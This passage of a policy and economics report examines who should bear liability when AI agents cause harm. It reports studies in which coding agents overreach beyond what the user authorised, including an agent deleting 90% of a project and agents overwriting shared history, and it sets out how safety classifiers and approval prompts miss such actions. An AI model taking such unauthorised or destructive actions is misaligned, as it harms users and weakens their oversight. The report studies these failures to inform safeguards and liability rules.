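People also struggle when they set permissions calmly. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an imaginary assistant could share in various situations. Participants often allowed more than the task needed, and often less. The researchers also built a system that predicted people's choices with 85% accuracy. It could spare users many questions, but it would mispredict about one choice in seven, and even its correct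 predictions would repeat users' mistakes.

A sensible rule can also fail because software does not recognise the actions it covers. Yan built a program that sorted agents' tools into categories by their descriptions, so that a rule such as "never delete anything" would apply to all of them. In a simulation, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11% but led to more unnecessary prompts.

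The provider's own check also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up some code changes without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

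Anthropic could have caught more of these actions by accepting more false alarms. The fast filter at the start of the check missed only 6.6% of them when used alone, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the slower review cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The result is a big improvement for someone who had switched off all checks, though Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually read every prompt. The company chose this balance between misses and false alarms for all its customers, most of whom will never know about the choice.

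Public reports of damage show how these failures combine. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which agents had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have. They found contributing causes in three places, and many reports had more than one:

| Where the cause lay | Reports | Typical problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
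| **The product's safeguards** | 218 | Limits that did not cover the harmful action, or fixed rules that were too loose or too strict for the task |
| **The model** | 168 | A wrong goal, or a task taken too far |
| **The user's review** | 105 | Approving everything automatically, or a prompt that did not show what the command would do |

In one case, protection against deletion was too strict to let an agent do the ordinary job of clearing up duplicate files, so the user switched it off. Nothing was then left to stop the agent, which later deleted 90% of the project. The user and the provider each bear some of the blame.

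The reports cannot show how often agents cause damage or which safeguard works best. Most came from issue trackers, where developers report software faults, so complaints about the product may be overrepresented, and nobody reports the disasters that a safeguard prevented. An AI agent also did much of the sorting, although the researchers checked its work. Still, the same causes appeared across 13 products from different companies, so they are unlikely to be specific to one provider.

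Of the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved losses that nobody could fully recover. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tests with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the system held the changes from the other three for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. The user still has to give approval, but can see the effects of the finished changes instead of guessing what a command will do.

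A company cannot undo a password leak and can rarely reverse a payment that has reached a fraudster, but it can delay some payments. If the furniture maker's bank held the first payment to any new account for two days, the real supplier might ask about its missing money before the €38,000 was sent.

The product a model runs in can matter more than the model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents about 7,500 times on innocent requests, such as tidying a folder, and counted how often the agents did something the user had not authorised. Three products that let the agent continue without asking overreached in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. The fourth, which asks before continuing, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5%. The same model's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. An agent that stops more often has fewer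 chances to overreach, and Qu and colleagues did not test whether a person would have answered its questions well.

Clear instructions helped too. In a set of paired tests, Claude Code never overreached when the request included a passage on what it could touch. When the researchers removed only that passage, it overreached in 17.1% of the tests. Users rarely write such passages for a quick job, but a provider could have its agent propose the limits and ask the user to confirm them. Users reject plans often enough that they might read the proposed limits.

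### What the results mean for each position

Holding approvers accountable for every routine prompt is hard to defend when most people approve a clearly dangerous command. A mistake can still be careless even if most people make it, and some approvals are inexcusable. But an employer that expects its staff to catch what 86% of testers missed needs some evidence that its own prompts are easier to judge. Asking for approval only on a few important decisions, described in plain words, is reasonable but unproven, because none of these studies tested it with people who knew they would be held accountable for their choices.

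Providers, by contrast, control most of what went wrong in the experiments. They decide how many prompts people see, what the prompts show, which mode is the default and how many false alarms to accept. A provider that has measured how rarely people catch dangerous commands can no longer claim to have relied on them to do so. Qu and colleagues' results would help an American plaintiff who has to show that a safer design was available. But a missed command does not by itself prove a defect, since no check catches everything. Whether liability would lead providers to pay for better checks is a separate, economic question.

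A provider's error rates may not hold for a deployer's own work, so a safety case needs tests that resemble that work. Different versions of Anthropic's classifier missed 11%, 17% and 81% of bad actions in different tests. People and classifiers may also tend to miss the same actions. If they had failed independently in Anthropic's experiment, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. The testers refused six, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

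A board that demands more approvals to look careful may make its agents less safe. It would do better to ask who reads the logs. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 63% required approvals or warnings before risky actions, but only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Officers can also choose some settings for the whole company instead of leaving them to individuals. Garner Health, an American company, made Anthropic's automatic check the default for all 550 of its employees.

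Dividing accountability by control requires distinguishing professional configurers from people who adjust their own settings. The poor results for preset rules come almost entirely from the second group. Yan's participants had four broad categories and did not know what the assistant would do, and many Claude Code users loosened their rules because prompts slowed them down. A configurer in a finance department can study past invoices, test a rule before using it and have the bank enforce it, as with the list of verified accounts.

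No study here measured how well professionals configure permissions, and the file reports show that strict limits fail when they do not fit the work. But it is fair to expect more from someone whose job is to set the limits, with the time and information to do it, than from someone who clicked "don't ask again" to dismiss a prompt.

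## What economic models say about who should pay

Safety requires money or attention, and the person who spends it often does not get the benefit. A provider that adds a warning about changed bank accounts pays its engineers to build it, while the savings go to its customers and their clients. Economists who study liability look for rules that correct this mismatch. They are more concerned with who will spend money to prevent future losses than with who deserves blame.

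### Care, cost and harm

The basic model has two parties who can take care, such as a provider and an approver. Care by either one reduces the expected harm, which is the number of harmful actions multiplied by the average loss. The total cost to everyone is the harm that still occurs plus whatever the two parties spend on preventing it:

*H* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *a*) + cost of the design + cost of reading prompts

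Here *H* is the harm if nobody takes care, *d* is the share that the provider's design prevents, and *a* is the share of the rest that the approver catches. Each party should keep spending as long as another euro prevents more than a euro of harm, and a good rule makes this worthwhile even for selfish parties. A better design leaves less for the approver to catch, so reading each action becomes less valuable.

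Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, explain that parties would agree on the best precautions without a liability rule if they could bargain without friction and knew everything relevant about the risk. With AI, however, the companies along the supply chain know different things about the system, and the victim may have no contract with any of them.

A common rule of thumb assigns the loss to the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. According to Li and colleagues, an EU expert group recommended in 2019 that losses from new digital technologies fall on the least-cost avoider or on whoever can insure most cheaply.

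Holding the cheapest avoider liable fails if they are too poor to pay. Someone who owns €20,000 can lose at most €20,000, so they have the same financial reason to prevent €100,000 of harm as €10 million. Economists call such people "judgment-proof".

### A bookkeeper with €20,000

Suppose a self-employed bookkeeper uses the invoice agent to pay bills for dozens of client companies. Each month the agent requests approval for 10,000 payments. Five of them would go to fraudsters and cost a client €100,000 each, so the expected harm is €500,000 a month.

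If the bookkeeper spends one minute reading each prompt, the work takes 167 hours a month and costs about €5,000. It would stop 13.6% of the fraud if the bookkeeper caught fraud at the same rate as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. The provider could also redesign the agent to check each bank account against a verified list, which would cost €50,000 a month and stop 80% of the fraud. The 13.6% comes from coding rather than bookkeeping, and all the other figures are invented.

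| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **None** | €0 | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| **Reading only** | €5,000 | €432,000 | €437,000 |
| **Redesign only** | €50,000 | €100,000 | €150,000 |
| **Both** | €55,000 | €86,400 | €141,400 |

Both precautions are worthwhile. After the redesign, reading still saves €13,600 and costs €5,000.

A court looking for the least-cost avoider should compare the table's totals, which include the remaining harm, rather than the cost per fraud stopped. Reading costs about €7,350 for each fraud it stops, and the redesign costs €12,500. Comparing only these figures would lead the court to put the loss on the bookkeeper, even though reading alone leaves €432,000 of harm.

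Whether reading the prompts is still worthwhile after the redesign depends heavily on how many of the remaining frauds the bookkeeper catches. If the bookkeeper caught only 5.2% of them, as Anthropic's testers did with the commands its classifier missed, reading would save about €5,200, barely more than it costs. If the redesign also cut the number of prompts to 1,000, reading them would cost only €500 and would clearly be worthwhile again.

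Now suppose only the bookkeeper pays for the harm. The first fraud takes the bookkeeper's whole €20,000, and the other four take nothing more. Reading would save that money only if it stopped all five frauds, which would happen in about one month in 21,500. Even with a single fraud a month, €5,000 of reading would save the bookkeeper only €2,720 on average. So the bookkeeper clicks "approve" without reading. The provider owes nothing and does not redesign the agent, and the clients lose €480,000 that nobody repays.

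If only the provider has to pay, it spends €50,000 on the redesign to avoid €400,000 of liability. The bookkeeper still has no reason to read, but the total cost is €150,000, just €8,600 above the minimum, and the clients get all their money back.

Residual liability can achieve the minimum. *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes it for robots that people still partly control. Under this rule, the bookkeeper pays for a fraud after failing to read the prompts properly, and otherwise the provider pays. The €20,000 is now enough to make the bookkeeper careful, because reading removes the liability altogether instead of slightly reducing it. Even after the redesign, at least one fraud gets through in about two months out of three, so a careless bookkeeper could expect to lose about €13,400 in a month, while reading costs only €5,000. Once the bookkeeper is careful, the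 provider faces €432,000 of liability. The redesign cuts this to €86,400, so the provider carries it out.

This result holds only if courts can tell whether the bookkeeper read before approving or just clicked. They must also hold a careless bookkeeper liable even though a careful one would probably have missed the same fraud. Courts often ask whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the loss, and a catch rate of 13.6% fails that test. If bookkeepers could escape liability on that ground, they would again have no reason to read.

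### When customers pay more for safer agents

So far, the provider has had no way to earn money from safety. Suppose instead that its customer is a large accounting firm that is liable for all the harm, can afford to pay for it, and can tell how safe each agent is.

If the firm's staff read the prompts, the redesign would cut the firm's liability by €345,600 a month, so the firm would pay up to that much extra for the safer agent. The provider could charge €150,000 more, spend €50,000 on the redesign and keep €100,000. The staff would still read the prompts, because doing so would save the firm €13,600 in liability and cost it €5,000. The provider would therefore redesign the agent and the staff would read the prompts, even though the provider owes the victims nothing.

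The redesign would lower the bookkeeper's expected loss from €20,000 to about €13,400, so it is worth about €6,600 a month to them, far less than the €50,000 it costs. But a provider can sell the same redesign many times. Eight such bookkeepers would together pay enough to cover the cost, even though each cares about only a small part of the harm.

None of this works if customers cannot tell which agent is safer. A provider could then charge the higher price without making its agent safer, so sensible customers would refuse to pay it.

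An older model by Hay and Spier comes to much the same conclusion. According to the summary in Obidzinski and Oytana's *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (2024), the customer alone should pay for harm to others if the customer has enough money, and otherwise the manufacturer should cover what the customer cannot pay. Hay and Spier's rule is sometimes called residual liability too, but it makes the manufacturer cover the shortfall even if the customer was careless. In the example, the provider would redesign the agent because it would owe nearly all the damages. The bookkeeper still would not read, since reading would lower their expected bill by only about €1,200.

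### Making the manufacturer pay for what is left

Guerra and colleagues argue that the manufacturer invests in safety because it pays for the accidents that careful people cannot prevent. This holds even if customers do not recognise safety or pay extra for it. They point out that operators who can avoid liability by being careful have no reason to pay more for a safer robot.

Their model treats research as a lasting precaution, which the manufacturer pays for once and which makes every use safer. The expected harm is

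(*w* × *z* ÷ *r*) × *p* × *L*,

where *w* is how much the operator uses the robot, *z* is how much the victim does that exposes them to it, *r* is spending on research, *p* is the chance of an accident given how careful both people are, and *L* is the loss. The manufacturer should spend until the last euro of research prevents one euro of harm, which happens when *r* equals the square root of *w* × *z* × *p* × *L*. If customers use the robot four times as much, the best research budget doubles.

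Residual liability makes the manufacturer choose this amount. In a competitive market it also makes safer robots cheaper, since the price must cover the manufacturer's future liability, so a customer who looks only at the price would end up with a safe robot. *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (Chopard and Musy, 2025) finds that a related rule works for medical AI, under which producers are strictly liable and users are liable only when at fault. It also finds an efficient rule under which only the doctor is liable.

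Under residual liability, careful operators use the robot too much because they don't pay for the accidents that remain. Guerra and colleagues would let the manufacturer charge for each use. In the bookkeeper's case, €86,400 of remaining harm spread over 10,000 requests comes to €8.64 each. With that charge, the bookkeeper would stop using the agent for payments where it saves less than €8.64.

A bigger problem is that many people click through permission prompts. In the model, everyone takes care because the rule gives them a reason to. But under that rule, a careless operator frees the manufacturer from liability. A provider that expects the bookkeeper to approve without reading can therefore save €50,000 by keeping the old design, and the clients can recover only €20,000.

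The manufacturer also gains from proving that the operator was negligent. Guerra and colleagues consider this an advantage because manufacturers would build recording equipment into their robots and usually have the best information. With an AI agent, however, the provider designs both the approval screen and the audit log, and it would benefit from a log that records every hasty approval but not the information the screen omitted.

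Combining the two versions of residual liability would make the provider pay when the bookkeeper was careful and cover whatever a careless bookkeeper could not pay. The provider could then no longer profit much from a bookkeeper's carelessness, because it would still owe all but €20,000 of the damages.

### When people pay too little attention

Obidzinski and Oytana assume that people find it harder to stay alert when a system does more by itself. "Sophisticated" users know this about themselves, and "naive" users do not. A single manufacturer chooses the system's level of autonomy and its price. Their numerical example, which uses no currency, compares three options. Each time users have to step in, the effort counts as a loss of 40 to them, on top of any harm they cause.

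| System | How often the user steps in | Average harm each time | Development cost | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **None** | Always | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| **Less autonomous** | 60% of cases | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| **More autonomous** | 20% of cases | 30 | 25 | 39 |

The more autonomous system is better overall, even though its users do more harm when they step in. But if users pay for all the harm, the manufacturer earns more from the less autonomous system (11, compared with 7) at prices everyone will accept, because naive users won't pay for protection against mistakes they don't expect to make.

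If the manufacturer pays for all the harm, it loses 1 on the less autonomous system and earns 1 on the better one, so it sells the better one. However, it can earn 2 by raising the price and selling only to sophisticated users, who make up three quarters of the market, leaving the other users without a system.

The same figures imply an even worse outcome, because the manufacturer could earn 5.5 by selling the less autonomous system at a high price to sophisticated users. The total cost would then be 44.5, compared with 41 when users paid for the harm. In this example, making the manufacturer liable does not improve the system, and a quarter of users go without it.

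In general, the paper concludes only that manufacturer liability can encourage investment but may slow the spread of a useful technology. Manufacturer liability is unnecessary in a version of the model where all users know their limits and can choose to concentrate harder. The model assumes that harm occurs only when a person steps in, so it poorly describes an agent that deletes the wrong files by itself.

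*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies people who trust a system too much. In its model, the user of an AI prediction can make an effort to judge whether acting on it is wise. If users know how accurate the system is, they should bear all the liability, because they will then make the right effort and pay the manufacturer enough for it to make the right investment.

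Users who overestimate the system's accuracy put in too little effort. Suppose the redesigned agent stops 80% of fraud, but the bookkeeper believes it stops 95%. Reading would then seem to save €3,400 a month, less than the €5,000 it costs, when it really saves €13,600. The bookkeeper would stop reading, even if they had enough money to pay for all the losses.

The manufacturer can also exploit users' misjudgment of its improvements, investing too little if they are slow to notice them and too much if they exaggerate them. Making the manufacturer pay part of the damages may correct this, but it also gives users less reason to think for themselves. Obidzinski and Oytana find that sharing liability helps under some conditions, but they do not identify a share that always works.

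### When customers cannot see how safe the agent is

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, March 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who uses an AI system that sometimes gives plausible but unfounded advice. Before taking a risky step such as surgery, the expert can pay to check the advice. The developer can invest in accuracy, but customers cannot see whether it has done so.

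If the expert is liable, they check the AI's advice exactly when checking is worth the effort. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because it does not pay for mistakes and cannot charge more for accuracy that nobody can see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert may check too little. Sometimes the expert avoids useful AI advice because they know they won't check it and fear that a mistake would hurt their reputation.

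De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the expert liable can be the better rule only if it leads the expert to check. Once the system is so accurate that checking is no longer worth the effort, the developer should be liable. The best rule may therefore change as AI improves. For low-risk activities, where the expert would go ahead even without AI advice, making the developer liable is always better.

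Much depends on how good people are at checking. One of the paper's illustrations assumes that a check reveals 80% of unfounded answers. Its formulas imply that a liable expert would check if the system's accuracy was between about 14% and 89%. If a check revealed only 13.6%, with everything else unchanged, that range would shrink to between 36% and 46%. With these numbers, liability would prompt checks only on agents too inaccurate to trust with payments, so there would be little reason to make the approver liable.

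Better checking can also backfire. A developer that expects experts to catch more of its mistakes may spend less on avoiding them, and the system can end up less accurate than it should be.

The paper also considers making the developer liable only if the expert checked. This encourages checking, sometimes too much, and leaves fewer cases where the expert alone should pay. But the expert has to be able to prove that they checked.

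*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a very different conclusion about liability. It considers one provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. The companies bear the cost of accidents. The provider invests in safety first, and the companies then bargain with it over fees and invest in safety themselves.

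The provider can charge more for a safer model, but bargaining gives it only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little in safety. The companies tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's profits, since each wants an advantage over its rivals. When the provider invests more, the companies invest less, but overall safety does not fall. The provider invests more if customers pay a flat subscription than if they pay for each unit of text the model processes.

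Tsoy finds that safety does not change if a regulator only moves part of the existing liability from the companies to the provider, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. Adding new liability increases safety if companies can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it can reduce safety by lowering the profits that make investment worthwhile.

The two papers disagree mainly because Tsoy's customers know how much the provider has invested before they agree on a fee. In their model, De Chiara and colleagues find that making the expert liable leads to the best result if accuracy is visible. Tsoy's result about moving liability also assumes that the provider and each company negotiate the fee and the company's safety spending together. A bookkeeper who accepts standard terms on a website negotiates neither. The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

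### How insurers can demand a better design

Insurance can compensate victims and help customers judge an agent's risk. An insurer that covered the bookkeeper's clients in full would need to charge at least €500,000 a month if the bookkeeper used the old agent without reading, but only €100,000 with the redesigned one. The bookkeeper could see from the difference in premiums what the redesign is worth, even without knowing anything about software. An insurer with thousands of customers can also compare agents' loss records, which a single customer cannot do.

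Insurers can make a particular design a condition of cover. For example, they might require that the bank enforce a verified list of accounts, that the agent have its own login, or that the company keep its logs for three years. An insurer can act before a loss by refusing cover until the configurer changes the settings, whereas a court decides who pays afterwards.

Badly designed insurance makes people less careful. If the bookkeeper paid the same premium with either agent, the bookkeeper would have no reason to choose the safer one, and the insurer would also cover losses from payments the bookkeeper approved without reading. A deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, restores some of the incentive to be careful. Insurers can also set the wrong conditions, such as requiring a person to approve every payment, which is easy to verify but adds to approval fatigue.

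In 2025 and 2026, some insurers began to exclude AI risks while others began to sell cover for them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. Insurers are cautious partly because many customers use the same models, so one faulty update could cause thousands of claims in the same week.

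Specialist firms, by contrast, have begun to insure against losses caused by AI. In 2025, Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected, and it assesses each tool before covering it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. These products come close to the ideal of basing cover on how the agent performs, but they are too new to have much of a claims record.

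Insurance exclusions can weaken accountability even if the law stays the same, because a company without cover may be unable to pay. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models how exclusions affect contracts for human oversight. Clients cannot easily see whether a firm's staff can still catch an AI system's mistakes, so the firm might promise a large payment if its staff miss one. If clients can prove only half of these failures, the payment must be at least twice the loss to compensate them on average. The firm must be able to afford that payment, and a court must be willing to enforce it.

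English courts can enforce a promise to pay more than the loss if the payment protects a legitimate interest. Bauer argues that keeping human oversight effective could be such an interest, but that courts would recognise it only in a market where these promises already work. If insurers withdrew for long enough, firms could no longer make credible promises, courts would stop recognising the interest, and the practice might not return when insurance did. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, knows of no court that has recognised this interest yet. A computer has checked the core of the mathematics, but the argument depends on courts behaving as assumed in the model.

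### An agent built by one firm and configured by another

Most of these models have one manufacturer and one user, and even Tsoy's supply-chain model treats each company as a single decision-maker. A typical office agent also has a configurer, who often works for the same deployer as the approver, so some of the models' assumptions fit office agents better than others.

| Assumption | Where it matters most | How well it fits |
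| --- | --- | --- |
| **Customers can see how safe the agent is.** | Tsoy's result that moving liability changes only the fees | Fairly well for a bank that runs its own tests, badly for a small firm, and less well after each update |
| **The user can pay for the harm.** | Arguments for making the user solely liable | Well for large companies, badly for employees and many small firms |
| **A court can tell whether the user took care.** | Residual liability, as Guerra and colleagues propose it | Well for settings in a log, badly for a person's attention |
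| **Users know how much to trust the agent.** | Full user liability in Obidzinski and Oytana's model of automation bias | Doubtful for approvers, better for configurers who test the agent |

These differences suggest judging the deployer's care mainly by its configuration. A court can check whether the daily limit was €10,000 or €500,000 and whether the bank enforced a verified list, but it can hardly find out whether a clerk thought about an invoice before approving it. If the deployer's settings were reasonable, residual liability would make the provider pay for any harm that still occurred. If the settings were careless, the deployer would pay, and the provider would cover any shortfall only if the law combined both versions of the rule.

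The models apply least well to employees. The clerk at the furniture maker cannot pay €38,000, does not choose the agent and cannot offer the provider more money for a better screen. It makes more economic sense to hold the employer liable and let it train, reward or discipline the clerk.

The timber fraud also differs from the bookkeeper's case because the furniture maker lost its own money. De Chiara and colleagues note that users who bear all the harm behave as if they were legally liable, so the furniture maker already has a reason to verify bank accounts. A liability rule would mainly affect the provider, which has little reason to improve the approval screen if companies like the furniture maker cannot judge its quality before they buy.

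## Whether accountability has changed design in other industries

In economic models, whoever pays for harm spends money to prevent it. Nobody has measured whether this holds for the companies that build and use AI agents, and the EU's new product liability rules only start to apply in December 2026. Older industries have decades of records, which researchers search for a time when some companies suddenly became accountable for more. They then compare those companies with similar ones whose accountability did not change, usually by counting accidents, patents or new products. Accidents are the best measure of safety, but so many things affect them that the effect of a legal rule is hard to isolate.

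### Lawsuits and accident rates

Product liability grew quickly in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s. If it made products much safer, accidents should have declined faster than before. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) review studies of three industries, and none of the studies found a faster decline.

| Product | Growth in liability | Change in safety |
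| --- | --- | --- |
| **Small aircraft** | Manufacturers' spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. | The fatal accident rate kept falling, but more slowly than before. |
| **Motor vehicles** | More people sued over how badly cars protected them in a crash. | The study found no effect on road deaths between 1950 and 1988. |
| **A combined childhood vaccine (DPT)** | Lawsuits rose from an average of 2 a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87. | The vaccine stayed essentially the same. |

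In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that liability can improve safety only beyond what customers and regulators already demand. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, so a carmaker has good reason to avoid defects even if nobody can sue. Polinsky and Shavell also point out that liability is expensive, because legal costs roughly equal the compensation that victims receive.

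In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) object that these studies compare strict liability with negligence. Manufacturers already had to pay for carelessness before strict liability arrived, so the studies cannot show how safe products would be if nobody could sue. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual products, because much of the technology that makes a plane fly also keeps it from crashing, and vaccine makers have few alternative designs to choose from. They point instead to interviews from 1983, in which executives of large companies reported that liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, though the same executives often could not tell from the lawsuits what to change.

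In their reply, Polinsky and Shavell deny wanting to abolish liability for all widely sold products, and say their critics cite no study showing that product liability reduced accidents. They had left out interviews with executives because these do not measure accidents.

The evidence suggests that stricter liability may have produced a small improvement in these industries, or brought improvements forward, but did not produce a large one. The study of motor vehicles also examined five specific safety problems, such as the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto. It concluded that manufacturers would eventually have made the improvements without liability, but that liability probably hastened some of them.

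Polinsky and Shavell's reasons for doubt are weaker for AI agents than for cars. Newspapers and public agencies publish crash tests, while a small firm can hardly find out how often an invoice agent pays the wrong account. No regulator inspects office agents as the American aviation authority inspects aircraft. Polinsky and Shavell also accept that the case for liability is stronger when the victim is not the manufacturer's customer, because the manufacturer then loses no sales by causing harm. The neighbour whose home flooded after three companies' agents turned off the heating upstairs is such a victim. The furniture maker whose agent paid the fraudster is a customer and can stop buying the agent.

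### What a scandal did to scanners

In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans. The hospital had changed the scanner's settings. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, learned of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals. It concluded that the manufacturers had not broken its rules, because the scanners would not have caused overdoses if staff had used them as specified.

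The manufacturers changed the machines, although they could have blamed the hospitals. Some added alerts that warned staff about high doses, and some adopted a different method of reconstructing images that needed much less radiation. Members of Congress also proposed a law requiring certification for the people who operate such machines, but Congress never passed it.

Galasso and Luo (2019) measured this response in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* by comparing patents for controlling or reducing radiation with patents for other features of radiation equipment. After the scandal, the safety patents increased by about 110% relative to the others. Relative to patents for other medical devices, they increased by between 36% and 87%. The absolute increase was small, at fewer than two extra patents a year in each of eight technical categories. But hospitals also became more likely to replace or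 upgrade their CT scanners, so manufacturers had a commercial reason to make safer ones.

This is good evidence that a mistake by users can lead manufacturers to redesign a product. It is weaker evidence that liability does, because the liability rules had not changed. The New York Times had published more than 20 articles on medical radiation in two years, and patients and doctors became more worried about it. Customers who can see a danger seem willing to pay for a safer design, as the economic models predict.

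A provider of AI agents could respond much faster. The increase in radiation patents only became statistically clear in 2013, whereas a software company can add a warning about changed bank details in a week. But the provider may never face the same pressure, because a company that has paid €38,000 to a fraudster would usually rather not tell anyone, whereas a radiation overdose frightens future patients.

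### When the supplier has the money

Liability can also drive useful products off the market, especially if victims sue a company that had little to do with the design. Vitek, an American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the plastic and had earned only a few thousand dollars from these implants. According to *Punishing Robots* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), DuPont won every case, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

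Other suppliers feared being sued and stopped selling materials to makers of all kinds of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because those were at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American companies reduced their patenting more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials abroad. DuPont and other plastics makers patented as much as before in their own field.

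In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patents began a gradual recovery four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but their study measures innovation, not safety, and the estimate does not subtract any harm those devices might have caused.

A small company that builds an agent on a large developer's model resembles Vitek. If it goes bankrupt after a costly failure, its victims have a strong reason to look for a richer defendant. Under the EU's product liability rules, they could claim from the model developer if the model itself was defective. The developer might respond by refusing to supply companies whose agents handle payments or medical records. It is unlikely to abandon agents, because they are a much larger part of its business than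 jaw implants were of DuPont's. But the experience with implants supports the EU's decision to exempt component makers from liability when the finished product's design is at fault. It also suggests that legislators should require small providers to carry insurance, so that victims have less reason to pursue a supplier.

### Redesigning a product during a lawsuit

A lawsuit can make a manufacturer slower to improve the product involved. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major set of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the same narrow category. Its competitors in that category also slowed, by about half as much. Other categories were unaffected, and applications recovered around the second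 year after the lawsuits ended.

One probable reason is that plaintiffs can use a redesign as evidence that the old design was defective. American lawyers therefore advise companies to think carefully before changing a product during a case. The devices that companies introduced during and after litigation do appear to have been safer, since a smaller share of the reported problems involved deaths or injuries. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many people used each device, so they could not calculate how often it harmed someone.

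A seven-year delay would be far too long for software. An engineer might need an afternoon to show the old and new bank accounts side by side, and every month without that change exposes thousands of customers to fraud. The EU's product liability rules discourage such delays, because a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective and a provider can be liable for withholding a safety update. American lawmakers could similarly protect providers that fix an agent quickly.

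The same study shows that accountability depends on public records. The FDA normally publishes reports of problems with medical devices, but from 1999 to 2019 it let manufacturers of certain devices send some of their reports to a separate database that the public could not see. The hidden database received 5.8 million reports, compared with 8.2 million in the public one. More public reports about a device made lawsuits more likely, but hidden reports had no such effect, because lawyers cannot sue over a pattern of failures they don't know about. Most failures of office agents today are also hidden from the public, because the evidence is in private audit logs.

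### Liability for the people who choose the tools

Product liability studies provide little evidence about customers who use a product at work. The closest evidence concerns doctors. Many American states have limited how much patients can recover for pain and suffering after medical negligence, which lowers the cost of a doctor's mistakes. If doctors buy safer equipment partly to avoid lawsuits, these limits should reduce demand for it.

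In *Punishing Robots*, Galasso and Luo report that medical device patents fell by an average of 15% in states that limited malpractice damages between 1985 and 2005. The fall was largest in the fields where patients sue most often. The most valuable patents did not decline, so the lost inventions may have been fairly minor. The overall fall suggests that users' liability can influence the companies that design their tools, even when patients aren't suing those companies.

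Doctors and hospitals are more like a company that deploys agents than like its accounts clerk, because they carry insurance, choose their own equipment and can pay more for a safer version. If a court holds the furniture maker responsible for what its agent does to other people, the furniture maker can demand a better approval screen from the provider, which is unlikely to hear about the problem if the clerk is blamed instead.

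Too much liability may discourage companies from investing in safer products. In a study of large American manufacturers in the early 1980s, Viscusi and Moore found that companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, except where those costs were very high. They interpret this as a sign that, on average, liability encourages investment in safer products. The finding is only a correlation, however, and companies with riskier products may have had other reasons to spend more on research.

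### Oil platforms after Piper Alpha

No explosion on the scale of Piper Alpha has occurred in British waters since Britain introduced safety cases for offshore platforms. Such disasters were already rare, so their absence is only weak evidence that safety cases work. Leaks of oil and gas are a better measure because they are much more common and can lead to explosions.

There is no good record of leaks from before the reform to compare with those after it. HSE, the safety regulator, only began its detailed leak database in October 1992, on the recommendation of the same inquiry that proposed safety cases. Companies had until November 1995 to get their safety cases accepted, but they had started to improve their platforms well before that, so even the early years of the database are a poor baseline.

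Recorded leaks have roughly halved since the mid-1990s, from somewhat more than 200 a year to around 100. Safety cases may have contributed, but a lot else changed:

- Companies had spent heavily on valves that cut off the flow of gas from pipelines, partly because new rules required it soon after the disaster.
- Responsibility for safety had moved to a regulator that did not also promote oil production.
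- HSE and the industry later ran campaigns aimed specifically at reducing leaks.
- British oil production peaked in 1999 and then fell by more than half.

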